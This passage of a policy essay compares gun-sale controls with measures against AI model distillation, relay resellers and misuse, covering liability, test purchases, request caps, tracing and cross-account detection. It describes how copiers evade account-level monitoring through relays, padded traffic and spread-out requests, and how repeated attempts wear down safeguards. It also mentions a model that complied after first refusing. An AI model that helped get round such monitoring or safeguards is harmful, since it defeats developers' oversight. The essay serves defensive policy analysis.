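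The substitute can also be cheaper and easier to misuse. A long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, cost $1.19 but didn't get as far. It occasionally refused a task, but complied when the testers asked again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review of models for cyber risk doesn't appear to cover open models so far. Restricting open models would also hurt some defenders. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend its systems when OpenAI's models broke into them in July 2026.

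Intermediaries may be shortening the delay. If a lab copies Claude through fraudulent accounts and then publishes its own model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets some of the benefit without needing an account. Sources differ on how much this copying, known as distillation, contributes to such labs' models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes a September 2026 advisory in which three US agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how those firms build models. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions against the labs, conceded earlier that year that the public record didn't show how central it was to any one of them. Stopping bulk copying would therefore probably lengthen the delay, but nobody can say by how much.

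### Liability for resellers and cloud companies

Stings and lawsuits seem to have made gun dealers more careful because dealers could lose their shops. Some businesses that operate between AI developers and their users also have a lot to lose, particularly cloud companies and aggregators that openly resell access to many models.

No country appears to have made such companies liable for letting barred users through. The nearest proposal in the United States is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, a House bill from April. It would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign firms that copy American models, along with "fraudulent account network providers". The government would put the attackers on a public list and consider them for the Entity List, and the president could freeze their property. Just Security argues that leaving sanctions optional is useful because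 the government can hold off if a lab stops copying. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill.

The threat would matter most to large labs that trade abroad. It would matter much less to a relay operator who hides his name and can open another relay for a few hundred dollars, much as front companies evade the Entity List. The operator needs accounts, servers and payment services, so pressuring the companies that provide these might work better. Just Security acknowledges that listing the labs would force cloud companies and model platforms to screen far more customers. Full sanctions could also cause trouble for American firms that have lawfully built products on Chinese open-weight models.

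The effect of any liability rule would depend heavily on its wording. If a cloud company were liable only for what it actually knew about a customer, it would gain by not looking, like the gun dealer who throws away his notes. The export rule on "awareness of a high probability" would give it more reason to ask questions. OpenAI now requires outside platforms to investigate suspected violations, which is a private version of the same idea, but the requirement is too new to have produced results.

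### Test purchases

An AI company could buy access from a relay, send a request with unusual wording, and see which of its own accounts the request arrived through. It could then close that account. Suppose a relay has 20,000 accounts and picks one at random for each request. The share of accounts that n test requests would expose is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)ⁿ,

or 63 percent after 20,000 requests and 95 percent after 60,000. At a tenth of a cent per request (an invented price), exposing 19,000 accounts would cost $60. If each account cost the relay $5, replacing them would cost it $95,000.

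A relay could protect itself by giving each customer only a few accounts, so the company would have to pose as many customers and keep buying as the relay opened new accounts. Buying from relays still seems worth trying, because the costs heavily favour the company. No AI company appears to have published results from such purchases. Zhang and colleagues' tests of relays come closest, but they checked which model customers were getting, and the researchers could not see which accounts the relays used.

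Investigators could also use test purchases to check legitimate resellers. An investigator could say that he works for a company in Shanghai and ask for access through a Singapore address, much as the callers in California told gun shops that the gun was for a boyfriend. No published evidence shows how many resellers would agree.

### Volume limits

Virginia's limit of one handgun a month worked against bulk buyers, and the AI equivalent might be a cap on requests per account. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Nvidia's plan for its own models, which includes request caps, time-based quotas and identity checks for users with high output needs. The reviewers gave Nvidia no credit for proof that its containment measures, including access controls, would be sufficient.

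The campaign that Anthropic attributed to operators affiliated with Alibaba suggests that per-account caps would do little. According to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, the campaign ran from April 22 to June 5 and used more than 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges over 45 days, or 26 a day. An ordinary programmer using a coding tool can easily exceed that daily average, so a cap low enough to restrict the copiers would also severely restrict everyone else. Some accounts must have been far busier than average, and a cap would slow those, but the operators could spread the work more evenly.

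If Anthropic halved what each account could do, the operators would need another 25,000 accounts. At the $15 minimum fee calculated above, these would cost $375,000, which a large technology company can afford. A cap would work better if each account required a different person with a real passport, but then the identity check would provide most of the protection.

### Records that allow tracing

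Police trace a recovered gun by its serial number, but a phishing email or a piece of malware has none. A developer that keeps its users' requests can search them for matching text, though developers have had more success tracing accounts than outputs. Anthropic says that metadata from the requests in Moonshot's campaign matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its published product plans.

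However, developers often can't trace a request past an intermediary. Qian points out that when a harmful request comes through a relay, the developer sees the relay's internet address instead of the user's. Legal aggregators can cause the same problem. According to the September advisory, some remove identifying data before passing requests on, and when a developer blocked one route, the copiers' software automatically switched to another.

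Two proposals, neither of which is in force, would make intermediaries keep records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* would have cloud companies keep records on the largest users of computing power and report high-risk ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further. It proposes logs tied to verified identities, checks against international watch lists, and penalties for noncompliant companies that range from fines to criminal prosecution.

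Requiring every legitimate aggregator to attach a stable customer number to each request could make illegal relays easier to spot, even though the relays would ignore the rule. A developer could then refuse bulk traffic that arrived without a number. The aggregator could keep the customer's name private unless an investigator had grounds to ask for it. A relay could invent numbers, so the developer would also need to check some of them with the aggregator. Full logs tied to names would help investigators more, but a leak could expose millions of people's private questions.

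Tracing also has to lead to consequences. A straw purchaser whom ATF traces may at least get a visit from an agent. The September advisory named six firms, but China's commerce ministry rejected the claims as "groundless and legally unsound", and Congress hasn't yet passed the bill that would authorise specific sanctions.

### Pattern detection across accounts

Suppose one in 200 requests from ordinary users concerns some narrow programming skill, and one in 100 of a copier's requests does. An account that sends 26 requests a day will usually send none of that kind, whether or not it belongs to the copier, so nobody can spot the copier by looking at one account. If the developer could group the copier's 25,000 accounts, it would see 6,500 such requests a day, twice the 3,250 it would expect from as many ordinary accounts. But if it looked only at its whole service, with a billion requests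 a day, the extra 3,250 would add less than 0.1 percent to about 5 million and be hidden by ordinary variation.

So the hard part is working out which accounts belong together. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defences look at one account at a time. Researchers are trying several alternatives:

- *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares a stretch of incoming traffic, possibly from many users, with honest traffic from the past.
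- *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) looks for signs of the dispatcher, the software that shares requests out among the accounts.

Copiers can adapt by padding their traffic with ordinary questions, or by increasing it so slowly that the detector starts treating it as normal. Innocent users also act alike, for instance when a whole class works on the same assignment. Qian adds that someone who splits a harmful project into innocuous pieces and sends them through different relay accounts leaves a much fainter pattern than a spammer.

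Detection and bans achieved little by themselves, according to Anthropic's own figures. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges from May through July to Alibaba. Even if that total includes all 28.8 million exchanges from the campaign Anthropic had already exposed, more than 122 million remain. If those came after June 5, Alibaba-linked accounts were sending more than 2 million requests a day, compared with 640,000 a day during the earlier campaign. For DeepSeek, Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July, about eighty times its total for the lab in February. Better detection could account for some of the increase, since Anthropic may have missed earlier traffic, but the campaigns clearly didn't stop when Anthropic exposed them.

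Companies could detect more by pooling what they know. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that Moonshot allegedly copied from 18 American models, so each developer saw only part of its activity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report from April that the companies were limiting what they shared because they didn't know what antitrust law allowed. In 2014, US regulators settled the same doubt about cybersecurity by stating that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing. They could issue a similar statement about AI at almost no expense.

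### Approval through an employer

An organisation that vouches for its staff has much more to lose than the owner of a throwaway account. Suppose a bank values its access to a restricted model at $5 million and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer would catch it sharing that access. The bank would want at least $500,000 to share it, compared with $15 for the account supplier. The Commerce Department relied on employers in this way when it restored access to Mythos in June.

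The early record looks good but is hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a distillation case, involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. But Fable is open to the public, so vetting can't explain why it appears so rarely. Both models were new, and Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so misuse may have been rare or gone unnoticed. The result supports the models' safeguards at least as much as it supports vetting.

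Anthropic's report also describes a weakness in access through employers. During a series of break-ins, criminals stole AI access keys from their victims' software vendors. They used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of the criminals had downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code.

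The key's owner hadn't agreed to share it, so the threat of losing access couldn't have deterred the misuse directly, though it might have made the owner guard the key better. Developers could require approved organisations to use keys that work only from their own networks, and to report suspicious activity within a day. A dishonest employee could still pass on answers, but would risk losing their job and perhaps being prosecuted.

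### Safeguards for every user

An intermediary's clean identity doesn't help get around a safeguard that treats everyone's requests alike. The chip-foundry rule works similarly when it is based on the transistors rather than the customer. Treating all requests alike also has the best reported results against bulk copying.

In October 2026, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic said that its new defences cut the data copiers could harvest by 90 to 99 percent. Copiers also got 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, the pieces of text in which a model works through a problem. With a 90 percent cut, Alibaba-linked accounts would have needed about 1.5 billion exchanges, instead of 151 million, to collect the same amount of data in three months. With a 99 percent cut, they would have needed about 15 billion. Traffic on that scale would be expensive and very hard to hide.

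These are early results from the company that built the defences, and copiers will look for ways around them. A 90 percent cut in data may also make the resulting model much less than 90 percent worse. If a model learns most of what it can from the first million answers, losing the next nine million may matter little. A better test would be to train models on data collected before and after the change and compare them.

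The burden on honest users seems small. Anthropic reports that its classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, so a programmer whose tools send 1,000 requests a day might have one blocked. Some developers also had to update their software, and Anthropic again charges for certain blocked requests. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) proposes another defence against people who copy a model through many accounts: changing how the model selects the words of its answers.

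More troubling, the September advisory advises developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers without telling them. This could spoil a copier's training data, and unlike a ban, it doesn't alert him that he needs to switch accounts. But The Next Web points out that an honest customer under suspicion would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. People whom Anthropic wrongly bans can at least appeal. Quiet alteration would be easier to defend if developers used it only on accounts they had already linked to a known campaign.

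### Is a partial barrier worth its cost?

Qian argues that blocking access rarely stops determined users and lets others profit from selling ways around it, as VPN sellers did under China's internet censorship. She also cites the harm to people whom account suppliers recruit to pass identity checks. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, likewise warns that restrictions can fail against determined actors while harming legitimate developers.

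This argument is strong, but regional limits explain only part of the demand for relays, since some customers just want a discount. Lifting every regional limit would reduce demand for foreign phone numbers and borrowed faces, but it wouldn't end demand for cheap access.

Supporters of restrictions reply that an incomplete barrier can still be useful. Representative George Whitesides is a sponsor of a bill that would have the government's standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation. He told CyberScoop that each month of delay "is a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs" (*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). His co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, worries that China can stay six to twelve months behind for 5 to 10 percent of the cost, then overtake American companies once those companies run out of money. Just Security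 stresses cost and attribution, arguing that labs will keep copying as long as it is cheap and unpunished.

Partial barriers have the most to offer against bulk copying, since a copier who gets a tenth of the data is probably worse off. But the barrier with good reported results applies to all users. Anthropic's limits on users were already in place when the number of exchanges it linked to Chinese labs rose sharply. Those limits may have slowed the labs somewhat, and no one knows how much the labs would have copied without them. Still, the evidence gives little reason to demand passports from more ordinary users to prevent bulk copying.

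The black-market objection is harder to answer for bans on individuals. A scammer who loses his account can buy discounted access from a relay and may end up paying less than before. But the relay may give him a weaker model, and its operator can read his plans and blackmail him. Some people will give up after a ban, but there appear to be no published figures on how many come back through an intermediary. Without such figures, it is hard to justify checks that would exclude many honest people. Bans should work better for models available only through approved employers, because relays would find that access much harder to replace.

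Preventing a single catastrophic use depends on how many tries a person gets. Suppose a model's safeguards block 99 percent of attempts to obtain some dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent. The chance of success is then

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 percent with five tries, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent with 100.

Attempts aren't really independent, since a good filter may block every version of the same question and a clever attacker learns from his failures. But the calculation suggests that identity limits can help by reducing the number of attempts, a use critics tend to overlook. If an attacker loses an account with each failure and can't easily get another, he may never reach his hundredth try.

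A relay takes away much of that benefit, because the account the developer closes belongs to someone else and the relay sends the attacker's next request through another. To limit the attacker's attempts, the developer would have to restrict the most dangerous abilities to users whose access a relay can't easily replace. That would burden biologists and security researchers but leave most people unaffected. Attribution helps less here than with bulk copying, because it may come only after the harm and may not deter someone who expects to die or doesn't care about prison.

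Delay helps against a catastrophe only if defenders can use the time. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Limits on accounts can't prevent that now, but Firefox's developers could deliver fixes sooner after publishing them. Other defenders can't move as fast. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted in The Next Web, says hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as ransomware crews do. AISI tested only hacking and warns against applying its results to other abilities, so its figure of four to seven months may be a poor guide to how long an access limit could delay biological misuse.
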